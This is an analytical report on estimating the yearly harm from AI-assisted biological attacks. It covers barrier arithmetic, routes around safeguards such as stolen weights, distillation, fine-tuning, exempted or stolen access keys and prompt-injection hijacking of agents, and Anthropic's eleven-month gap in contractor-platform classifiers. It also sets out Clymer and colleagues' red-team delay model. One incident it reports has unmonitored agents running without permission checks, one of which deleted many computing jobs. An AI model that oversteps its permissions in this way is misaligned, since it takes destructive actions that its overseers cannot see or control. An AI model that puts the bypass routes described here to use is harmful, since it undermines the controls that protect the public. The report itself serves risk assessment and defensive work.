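About 6% of participants in the laboratory trial run by the non-profit Active Site completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low rate to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time available and the participants' lack of laboratory experience. An analyst who multiplied that 6% by 20% because "only one novice in five has the necessary skill" would get 1.2%. That estimate would be five times too low, because the participants were novices and the 6% already reflects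 their lack of skill.

An estimate can legitimately multiply in a barrier that the trial left out, such as finding a supplier willing to sell the materials, which participants didn't have to do. Planning trials leave out more barriers, including the need for practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

An estimate of p₀ from past attacks already reflects the screening that existed at the time. If screening used to stop 30% of attackers and a new law raises that to 60%, the share who get through falls from 70% to 40%, so p₀ should be multiplied by 40/70, or about 57%. Multiplying by 40% would count the old screening twice.

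An analyst can count the same barrier twice, once in the number of attempts (N) and again in the chance of success. Righetti's figure of 2.6 attempts a year includes only people who could afford the equipment, so an analyst who uses it shouldn't also lower the chance of success to account for people who lack the money.

### Assuming that barriers are independent

Multiplying the pass rates of separate barriers understates the risk when the same attackers are likely to pass all of them. Someone who works in a biology laboratory, for example, may have the skill, access to equipment and an employer that a DNA supplier trusts. Suppose one attacker in ten is like this and has an 82% chance of passing each barrier, while the others have a 2% chance. Each barrier then lets through 10% of attackers on average, so multiplying gives 1% who pass two barriers. The true share is 6.8%, nearly seven times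 as high. With a third barrier of the same kind, multiplying gives 0.1% when the true share is 5.5%.

Misuse risk may come mainly from people who are already capable. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that neither Aum Shinrikyo nor the 2001 anthrax attackers were novices. It argues that the greater concern is people with some expertise who lack a particular piece of knowledge or equipment. Even when a list of barriers is long, most of them may not stop these people.

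Dependence between barriers can also strengthen them. If a supplier reports a suspicious order, the attacker's chance of avoiding police falls. Monrad and colleagues want better ways to pass such warnings to law enforcement. An estimate that treated screening and policing as unrelated would leave out this benefit.

### Treating a barrier as fixed

The 0.1% chance of success in the invented case could come from three barriers. Suppose 10% of attackers can make a workable plan, 5% of those have the skill to carry it out, and 20% of those can get the materials. If AI only raises the share who can make a workable plan, from 10% to 50%, the chance of success rises to 0.5%, as before. The table shows what happens if the other barriers weaken too.

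| Change | Success without AI | Success with AI | Successes the guarded model adds each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves planning only | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.008 |
| AI also raises the skill figure to 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.018 |
| Cheaper materials also raise that figure to 40% for everyone | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.036 |

In the last case the model's contribution doubles although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. Cheaper materials also help attackers who don't use AI, so the baseline doubles as well, from 0.010 to 0.020.

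Screening can weaken. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that new laboratory methods meant screening gene-length orders was no longer enough on its own, and that many current screening systems might need patches to cope with AI agents. They expect technical fixes to help but accept that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped. A developer that relies on screening therefore needs to check whether its own model makes screening easier to evade.

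### Whether a developer may take credit

An estimate of expected harm has to account for barriers outside the model. Treating every bypass of the safeguards as a completed attack would greatly overstate the risk, and could lead a developer to withhold a useful model for little gain in safety. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining limits on access with screening, detection and deterrence.

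The case against relying on these barriers is that a developer can't verify how well they work or keep them in place. NIST's duties under the US policy depend on funding, and a later administration could revise the policy. The most informative tests of screening are unpublished, partly to keep attackers uncertain, so developers may not know the failure rate. Also, if six companies all rely on screening to make their models acceptable, one screening failure raises the risk from all six.

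Each barrier could also lead companies to spend less on the other, since AI companies could point to DNA screening and DNA companies could point to AI safeguards. Even so, according to IFP, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has joined a public call for Congress to make DNA screening mandatory.

The objections are more serious when a release depends on the credit for outside barriers. Suppose a developer will accept up to 0.005 added successes a year. The guarded model in the invented case adds 0.008 without the credit, or 0.004 if outside barriers stop half of all attackers. If they stop only a fifth, it adds 0.0064, which exceeds the limit even though the model hasn't changed. The developer could publish the estimate with and without the credit, so that others can see when its decision depends on a barrier that someone else runs.

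## Routes that avoid the safeguards altogether

A red team that attacks a model's safeguards measures b, the chance that someone who faces them gets past them. But some attackers may never face them. A thief who copies the model can run it elsewhere without the classifier guards, and a contractor may work on a system where those guards are switched off. An estimate based on red-team results omits these people unless the analyst adds them separately.

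| Route | Safeguards the attacker avoids | Can the developer end the access? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | Classifier guards, monitoring and bans | No |
| Copy trained on the model's answers | The same | No |
| Fine-tuned version | Some or all refusals | Yes |
| Exempted customer | Some or all classifier guards | Yes |
| Stolen access key | Whatever the key's owner is exempt from | Yes, after discovering the theft |
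| Company system without safeguards | Depends on the system | Yes, after discovering the gap |

### Why better safeguards make these routes matter more

Let q be the share of attackers who reach an unguarded copy of the model. All of them get its help. The remaining 1 − q face the safeguards and get through with probability b, so the share of attackers who get help is

total exposure = q + (1 − q) × b

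This replaces b in the basic formula. The next table holds q at 1% and varies b.

| Bypass chance (b) | Total exposure | Part due to the unguarded copy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% | 5% |
| 2% | 2.98% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 91% |

An analyst can ignore a 1% chance of avoiding the safeguards when they are weak, but when the bypass chance b is 2%, the unguarded copy already accounts for a third of the exposure. Cutting b from 2% to 0.1% reduces total exposure by less than two thirds, and no improvement to the safeguards can bring total exposure below 1%. In the invented case, where the model adds 0.040 successes a year without safeguards, a bypass chance of 0.1% seems to reduce that to 0.00004. Including the unguarded copy raises the figure to 0.00044, eleven times as high.

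The formula also treats both kinds of access as equally useful, but bypasses often make the model's answers worse, which doesn't happen with an unguarded copy. If a bypass preserves only half the uplift, the unguarded copy's share of the added risk when b is 2% rises from a third to half.

q is a share of attackers, which can be very different from the share of users or traffic. The risk also depends on who those attackers are. Suppose one attacker in ten is a trained biologist, 10% of the biologists can reach an unguarded copy, and nobody else can. Then q is 1%. But if biologists account for 70% of the harm the model could add, the biologists who can reach the copy account for 7% of that harm.

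### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals a copy and has enough computing power can run the model privately, much as if the developer had published it. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but the thief can remove it with further training. The developer can't fix a vulnerability in the stolen copy or ban the person using it.

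Anthropic designed its AI Safety Level 3 protections to prevent theft by cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. However, thezvi notes that Anthropic's own policy recommends that developers prevent theft from significantly raising catastrophic risk, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Its current protections do not meet that standard.

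Anthropic lists ten security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights, allowing only approved software to run, and making staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Another limits how much data can leave the company's systems. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take almost 12 days, which would give Anthropic time to notice. The public report redacts caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't use the list to estimate the chance of theft.

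Whether the excluded attackers matter depends on the harm. A state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so a lone attacker would benefit only if the copy leaked. If a state has a 5% chance of stealing the model each year, and a stolen copy has a 2% chance of leaking, the yearly chance of a leaked copy is 0.1%. A criminal group might be less able to steal the model but more willing to sell it. The calculation is different for novel weapons, because Anthropic is mainly concerned there about groups with money and expert help, and a state that stole the model could use it directly.

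Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. Its models run at a growing number of sites with uneven security, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. Closing other routes also makes theft more attractive, so q may rise as b falls. If reducing b from 2% to 0.1% raised q from 1% to 2%, total exposure would fall only from about 3% to 2.1%.

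An attacker can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities into another model. The copy may have dangerous knowledge without the original's safeguards. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement on coding, cyberattack or biology tests.

One defence uses a smaller model to shorten and rephrase the text that Claude writes between actions, because that text is useful for training. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic tested its defences by training models on the resulting transcripts. The defences clearly reduced how much the models improved on coding and cyberattack tests, but the results for biology were mixed. In mid-July 2026 the rephrasing protected only Fable 5, and Anthropic called its defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

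### Fine-tuned models and exempted customers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Models learn to refuse through training, so more training can weaken their refusals, even if the customer doesn't intend it. Classifier guards can keep working, because the extra training doesn't change them. A developer can also screen the customer's examples and test the new version before anyone can use it.

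Red-team results for the standard model don't automatically apply to fine-tuned versions. Suppose refusals let through half of attackers and classifier guards independently let through 4%, so that b is 2%. If fine-tuning removes all refusals, b rises to 4%. With 10% of attackers using fine-tuned versions, total exposure is 2.2%. If the developer also fails to run its classifier guards on those versions, total exposure rises to 11.8%. Most of the fine-tuning service's safety in this example therefore comes from the classifier guards, and the developer needs to check that they run on every version.

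Developers also remove safeguards on purpose, by granting exemptions to some customers. Biologists studying dangerous viruses, for example, may need answers that a classifier would block. Anthropic manually vets customers who want access without its classifiers. It checks whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policies and how well it protects information. The last check matters because someone else could obtain a legitimate customer's access key if the customer's security is poor.

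Vetting an organisation doesn't vet everyone who works there. One hundred exempted organisations with 200 users each would give 20,000 people access, so the number of approved customers would be a poor measure of exposure. Many of those people would have scientific training, so even a low rate of abuse could matter. A useful count would include the people with access, the safeguards each of them can avoid, and any automated agents that run under the exemption. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic said it planned to keep developing its access controls for exemptions.

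A developer can also grant an exemption by offering a separate product. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more extensive blocking classifiers. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. An estimate for Fable 5 alone would leave out misuse of the same weights through Mythos 5.

### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

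Customers' software connects to a model with an access key. Someone who steals an exempted customer's key avoids the classifier guards, which still apply to keys stolen from ordinary customers. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. Partly for this reason, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers currently have agreements under which it keeps no data, and heavily regulated ones will probably object to the change, according to ai.rud.is.

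An attacker might also use prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an exempted customer's agent reads in order to hijack it. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. It argues that if hijacking agents were practical, people would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing for ordinary work, and no such operation appears to have succeeded. This is reasonable evidence that mass hijacking is difficult, but weaker evidence about a patient attacker who wants help from a single agent. That attacker would still have to find an agent with an exemption first.

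### The contractor platforms

The best-documented failure of this kind is the eleven-month gap in safeguards on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used to give feedback. It began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons, and lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the traffic carried a software flag meant only for internal use, which turned off the classifiers' blocking. The flag also turned off logging of exchanges the classifiers would have caught, so no reviewer saw them. The only way to look for misuse afterwards was to search the original transcripts.

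Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the individuals and small groups that Anthropic worries might seek known weapons. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given the attacker the necessary access.

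The company then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written in the transcripts it still had, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same system | 757 | None reported |
| Contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
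| Other contractor work | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes a weapons project would need many weeks of help.

The review is good evidence against obvious misuse outside red-teaming, but weaker evidence about the red-teaming work, where an attacker's questions would have seemed normal. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning even though the review found nothing in the 30. The shortness of the conversations is also limited evidence against misuse, because one session may give most of the help and one person can hold many sessions. The figures imply an average of about 2,700 exchanges per contractor.

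The low number of would-be attackers is a better reason to expect little harm. At Righetti's rate for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the chance that any of 50,000 people would attempt an epidemic weapon in eleven months is roughly one in 70. At his rate for people without a science degree, it is about one in 2,200. These figures assume that contractors were no more likely than other people to want such a weapon. The figures would be too low if someone took the job to get access, but that person would first have needed to know or guess that the safeguards were off.

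### The stolen contractor key

The access key mentioned earlier was a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get the key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026.

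The contractors hadn't obtained model weights or customer data. According to thezvi, the company also reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The blogger agrees that the contractors probably did not use the key for biological weapons and thinks distillation is the more serious worry.

The incident shows how two failures can combine. On a protected system, the contractors would still have faced the classifiers even with a stolen key. An analyst who multiplied the chance of a stolen key by the usual chance of a bypass would have missed this combination, because the same platforms had both problems.

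### The corrected rating

When Anthropic published its February Risk Report, the classifiers were still off, and it had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. This is why it later raised the report's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes that change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The misalignment rating changed because of a new judgment about current models, while the change to the weapons rating corrected an earlier mistake.

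The correction doesn't show how far Anthropic's estimate moved, because the ratings are not tied to numbers. Suppose the February estimate had used a bypass chance of 2% and had set q at zero. Finding that 0.1% of attackers could have used the contractor platforms would have raised the estimated total exposure only from 2% to 2.1%. With a bypass chance of 0.1%, the same finding would have doubled the estimate.

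### Gaps that nobody has found

Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that the company has other problems it doesn't know about. Its record supports this, since the classifiers were missing from one large system for eleven of the first fourteen months that the company used them. An estimate based only on known gaps would have put q for that system at zero throughout.

Another incident left even less evidence. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave agents an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, some agents ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company noticed only because the jobs disappeared. It believes the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If someone had used an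 unmonitored system to plan an attack instead, the company would not have had missing jobs to alert it.

At the end of August, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It had also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices, because the incidents behind the changes had happened on outside systems.

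A developer can look for missing safeguards by listing every system that can reach a model and sending each one test prompts that its classifiers should block. Anthropic already compares its own platform with Amazon's and Google's in this way, but such tests can't find a gap on a system missing from the list. thezvi suspects that a person who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have found a route that has no classifiers, rather than a jailbreak.

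Outside reviewers could check whether the list of systems is complete. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the Risk Report but had not done so for the August edition. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival developer, but rivals may have similar gaps. A developer would need evidence that q is below 0.1% to claim that fewer than one attacker in 1,000 can get a model's help, and testing the classifiers cannot provide that evidence.

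## Turning red-team results into a yearly risk estimate

Red-team results measure how hard safeguards are to defeat, but someone deciding on a release needs an estimate of harm. In May 2025 Clymer and colleagues published the fullest public method for deriving that estimate from red-team results. It treats safeguards as a delay. An attacker who spends weeks getting past refusals and bans has less time to work on the weapon and may give up before succeeding. The delay replaces b in the basic formula, so safeguards can stop an impatient attacker but barely affect a persistent one.

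The paper describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices make a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. The developer measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards, combines the result with experts' estimates to calculate the yearly risk, and compares that risk with a threshold.

### Measuring the delay

The developer starts with a set of dangerous requests that covers each stage of a novice attacker's project, in roughly the proportions the attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them. If some requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer can use safer substitutes, provided it has trained the safeguards to refuse them just as thoroughly.

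Red-teamers try to get as many of the requests answered as they can. Some are contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, who earn a wage and a bonus for success. They shouldn't own shares in the company, since that would give them a reason to favor release. Others take part in a public bounty and earn money only for the answers they obtain. Both groups can word requests however they like, start with the easiest and use any resource available to a novice, including bypasses that others publish or sell.

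A grader compares each submission with the unguarded model's answer and scores it from 0 to 1. Red-teamers see the score, which a real attacker wouldn't, and can try again after five minutes. A more realistic test would penalise wrong submissions, because a novice who acts on a wrong answer loses time.

Each red-teamer's record gives a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. If a red-teamer has 10 answers after 20 hours and 30 after 90 hours, evading the safeguards for 30 requests takes 90 hours. AISI notes that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer measures the time lost to account bans separately and adds it to the curve. Experts adjust these times for illegal tactics that red-teamers can't use.

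The test also has to reproduce how the developer fixes bypasses. In the paper's example, the developer updates its safeguards once a day after release. The experts in the example judge that a novice benefits from at most three answers a day, so during the test the developer also updates the safeguards whenever a red-teamer has had three requests answered. Otherwise, a red-teamer with a new universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the next update.

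Testing safeguards separately can attribute one safeguard's effect to another. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, examined two systems that seemed good at telling hazardous requests from benign ones. The model provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 points of this measured performance, while the added safeguards contributed −4.3 and 0.0 points. A developer that added up each safeguard's apparent delay could therefore count the same block twice. The study recommends evaluating the whole route between the user and the model.

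### The equations

If evading the safeguards clearly takes longer than the answers would save, the developer may not need a calculation. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, with these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts a year (N in the basic formula) | Experts |
| D | Average damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
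| f(t) | Distribution of the time attackers spend on an attempt | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Dangerous requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-team and ban tests |
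| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the guarded assistant | Calculated |

The yearly risk without the assistant, the yearly risk with the guarded assistant and the difference between them are

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

The integrals run from zero to infinity and average the chance of success over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. U is the expected harm per year that the guarded assistant adds. One more equation supplies the missing curve:

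p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to the unguarded assistant. Getting the same requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later. For example, suppose a novice makes three requests a day, and evading the safeguards for 90 requests adds 60 days. The novice then needs 90 days to make the progress that would have taken 30 days without safeguards.

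At least one copy of the paper has p_pre in place of p_none in the equation for R_none. This must be a slip, because R_none is the risk with no assistant at all, and p_none is listed as an input but would otherwise appear in none of the equations. Using the equation as printed would mean subtracting the unguarded risk from the guarded risk. In the invented case from the first section, that gives 0.018 − 0.050 = −0.032 successes a year, which is the negative of the risk that the safeguards remove. The guarded model actually adds 0.008 successes a year.

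### Three kinds of attacker

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack. Each month of work gives them a 0.02% chance of success without AI, or 0.1% with the unguarded assistant. Getting past the safeguards takes three months at the start and causes no delay after that.

| Attackers | Give up after | Success without AI | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
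| 6 | 2 months | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 3 | 6 months | 0.12% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 20 months | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.026 |

The assistant adds 0.040 successes a year without safeguards and 0.016 with them. If a success killed 10,000 people on average, U would be 160 deaths a year. The delay removes the first group's chance of success, halves the second group's and reduces the most persistent attacker's by only 15%. That attacker now accounts for about two thirds of the expected successes.

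The zero in the table shows a weakness in the equations. The six impatient attackers would have had a small chance of success without the assistant, but the equations assume that they spend both months trying to get past its safeguards. Their wasted time then counts as a benefit of releasing the model. With a twelve-month delay, U falls to −0.002, which would mean that the release reduced risk. A cautious analyst would assume that each group uses the assistant only when it improves their chance of success. That raises U from 0.016 to 0.018 for a three-month delay, and from −0.002 to 0.004 for a twelve-month delay.

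U depends on the spread of delays as well as the average. Suppose half of the attackers in each group find a bypass at once and the other half need six months. The average delay is still three months, but U rises from 0.016 to 0.022. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random quantity, so a developer should use the whole range of red-team results in the last equation, because the average alone could hide the attackers who get through quickly.

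### If the safeguards suddenly fail

A yearly estimate assumes that the safeguards stay as effective as they were in the test. To see what happens if they don't, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which attempts start at random times and a universal jailbreak defeats every safeguard on a chosen day. Attackers keep the progress they have made and then advance as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. The researchers average many runs to get the risk on each day, then convert it to a yearly rate.

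In the paper's example, the risk levels off after many months of deployment, climbs after the jailbreak appears and levels off again at a higher value. It passes the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, if that fails, restricting access. It can therefore correct the deployment in time if it notices the jailbreak within two months.

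The one-month limit is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, and the three-month lag depends on the example's inputs. Applying their method to the three groups above gives the following rise:

| Months since the safeguards failed | Successes the assistant adds, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.040 |

With a threshold of 0.030, the developer has a little under four months to respond. With a threshold of 0.020, it has about 20 days, so a response that takes a month would come too late. A developer whose normal risk is already close to its threshold therefore has to respond much faster.

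The lag also depends on when the simulation counts a success. The paper's pseudo-code counts it on the day the attempt would have ended, so someone prepared to work for 20 months who succeeds after five would be counted 15 months late. This doesn't distort a long-run yearly average, but it can make the lag look longer than it is. If the three-group example counted successes when they happened, the added risk would jump to 0.040 on the day the safeguards failed, because every active attacker would start making progress at full speed.

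That example is unusually harsh because it allows people to succeed even in the first month. If an attack takes several months of work, there is a lag, though it is shorter for people who have already done some of the work. A developer could run the simulation with both ways of counting and use the shorter lag to set its response time.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. A widely known jailbreak probably would, which would make the estimated lag too long. Restricting access also can't take back the answers attackers already have.

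### Which assumptions are cautious

The uplift model rests on six assumptions, and some of them overstate the risk only if the developer chooses the inputs with care.

| Assumption | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | Too low if quicker attacks are possible |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed and spread evenly | Cautious only if the number is high enough to cover bad years |
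| Attempts are independent | Doesn't affect the average unless attackers help one another |
| AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Too low if AI also increases attempts or damage |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards | Too low if they can skip the requests that safeguards block best |
| Novices benefit from a fixed number of requests a day | Depends on how the developer uses the number |

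The expected number of successes in a year is the sum of the attackers' individual chances, even if some attackers tend to succeed or fail together. That dependence does affect the chance of several successes in one year. The expected number also rises if one attacker passes useful results to another.

The assumption about the order of requests could favour the developer, since real attackers can look elsewhere for answers the assistant won't give. The test partly makes up for this by letting red-teamers start with the easiest requests. The paper also offers an optional, stricter scoring rule that would judge red-teamers by the stage of the project where they got the fewest answers.

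For the sixth assumption, Clymer and colleagues recommend an upper bound on the number of useful requests a day. That choice is cautious for deciding how often to fix bypasses during the test, because it gives red-teamers more answers between updates. But in the equation for p_post, a higher number makes the safeguards look better. Suppose evading them takes eight hours per request. At three requests a day, a month of progress needs 90 answers, which adds 30 days. If one request a day is enough, the same progress needs 30 answers, which adds only ten days. A cautious developer would therefore use a high number for the test and a low one for the equation.

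### Whether AI only saves time

The fourth assumption is about how AI helps. The equations are slightly more flexible than its wording, because experts can draw p_pre so that the assistant lets a novice succeed at something they could never have done alone, however long they spent. But the equations still assume that AI doesn't change the number of attempts, the damage, or the time people are willing to spend.

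Models of cyberattacks allow for more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* distinguishes efficacy uplift, a higher chance of success, from volume uplift, which means more attacks, and target uplift, the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. Clymer and colleagues' equations include only the first. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* writes the harm that AI adds through one type of attack as

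added harm = N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀

where N is the number of attacks, P the chance of success and h the harm per success, with AI (1) and without it (0). The paper's main calculation changes N and P and holds h fixed.

These other effects can outweigh the delay. Suppose the guarded assistant in the three-group example also leads to 50% more attempts, split among the groups in the same proportions, and raises the damage from each success by 20%. The added harm is then equivalent to 0.037 successes a year at the original level of damage, instead of 0.016. If the three middle attackers see progress and therefore continue for eight months instead of six, U rises to 0.022 with no change in the number of attempts or the damage. Developers can include these effects by using different values of a, D and f(t) in R_post and R_none.

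*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also represents safeguards differently, by multiplying the harm by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for published weights. In the three-group example, the three-month delay has the same effect as a factor of 0.4. If all ten attackers persisted for 20 months, the delay would match a factor of 0.8, so a factor estimated for one group of attackers may not apply to another.

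An exposure factor may suit cyberattacks better than a delay does, since an attacker may need only a few answers and waiting weeks for them may make little difference. It can also cover stolen accounts and stolen weights, which bypass the delay. However, the paper's values for the factor are illustrative assumptions. To replace them, auditors would need to measure how often unsuitable customers pass identity checks, how often monitoring fails and how well the weights are protected. The delay in Clymer and colleagues' method, by contrast, comes from a test that a developer can run now.

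### From an estimate to a safety case

The estimate is one part of a larger argument. Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk from a given class of harms above a chosen threshold. Three claims support it:

1. Only one route to harm could raise the risk that far. Experts judge this from tests of the unguarded model's abilities.
2. The risk through that route stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures. It must test before release, continue testing afterwards and correct a dangerous deployment within one month. The tests must give an upper bound on the risk for the coming month, even if the safeguards suddenly fail.
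3. The safeguards will stay in place or improve.

The second claim depends largely on whether the red team is a good stand-in for attackers. Clymer and colleagues argue that red-teamers are on average more skilled than novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large rewards for success. They also argue that the model behaves the same way in tests as after release.

The third claim has weaker support. It relies on the developer's own procedures and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. The gap in safeguards on Anthropic's contractor platforms involved no outsider, so a real safety case would also need evidence that the safeguards run on every system.

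Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in other safety-critical industries, raise a broader objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI, including the one by Clymer and colleagues, for concentrating on the decision to deploy. They argue that aviation engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design as well as by test results. An AI developer could similarly explain what it did during training to limit dangerous knowledge. The objection is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues, because much of their argument covers monitoring and correction after release. They mention filtering dangerous material out of the training data only as background.

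Feakins and colleagues also object when a safety case supports a claim directly with evidence and leaves out the argument connecting the two. They were discussing another paper, but the same problem occurs here. For example, "expert assessment" is the only support for the claim that the test requests represent what attackers would ask. A reader can't judge that claim without knowing who the experts were, what they considered and how much they disagreed.

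### Uncertain inputs and quick attacks

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is usually better than no model. In the three-group example, the unguarded assistant makes an attacker five times as likely to succeed. If we instead use the 1.42-fold figure from Hong and colleagues' trial, and assume that attackers use the assistant only when it improves their odds, U falls from 0.018 to 0.0008 with the same red-team results.

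Better red-teaming can't remove that uncertainty. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring uplift directly by studying people who use the models. Such studies would help experts estimate the gap between p_pre and p_none.

Choosing pessimistic values protects against underestimates but can make the result useless. If a developer doubles each of five inputs that multiply together, the estimate becomes 32 times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Publishing a central estimate next to the pessimistic one would show how much caution raised the result.

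The method also works poorly for harms that need few requests or little time. A developer that takes a month to respond can't stop a three-day attack, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. If there are many routes to harm, as with malicious software, a single set of requests may not cover them. The paper suggests testing an especially easy task, because people who can't get help with that one probably can't get help with the others.

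### Use since publication

Two international reviews of AI safety research cite the paper: the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). However, no developer appears to have published a misuse estimate using the paper's equations.

The closest real example is Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its own models, which is a different risk from misuse. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker from Anthropic says the report is, in their view, the first document from a leading AI company that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control. According to FAR.AI's summary, working with real deployments revealed important constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. A developer that tried Clymer and colleagues'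 method on a released model might find similar ones.

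## Published estimates for biological attacks

A few researchers and one developer have published the kind of estimates for biological attacks that Clymer and colleagues leave to experts. These estimates cover different events under different assumptions, and only one is for a world with stated safeguards in place.

### From a laboratory result to a yearly risk

In his report for GovAI, Righetti estimates what a worrying test result would mean for the public. He considers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. State programmes and weapons such as anthrax would need separate estimates.

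He supposes that a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that an expert panel finds AI also helps people write satisfactory attack plans. He estimates that, without further mitigations, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase he values at about $100 billion. If AI also helped people identify new dangerous viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

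The web summary of Righetti's report instead gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion a year. In the full report, 0.1% and 0.6% are the median answers of eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The gap between the two sets of figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

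The model multiplies five factors for each group of people and adds the results:

yearly chance = people in the group × share able to make the virus × share who get past police and other obstacles × yearly rate of attempts × chance that an attack starts an epidemic

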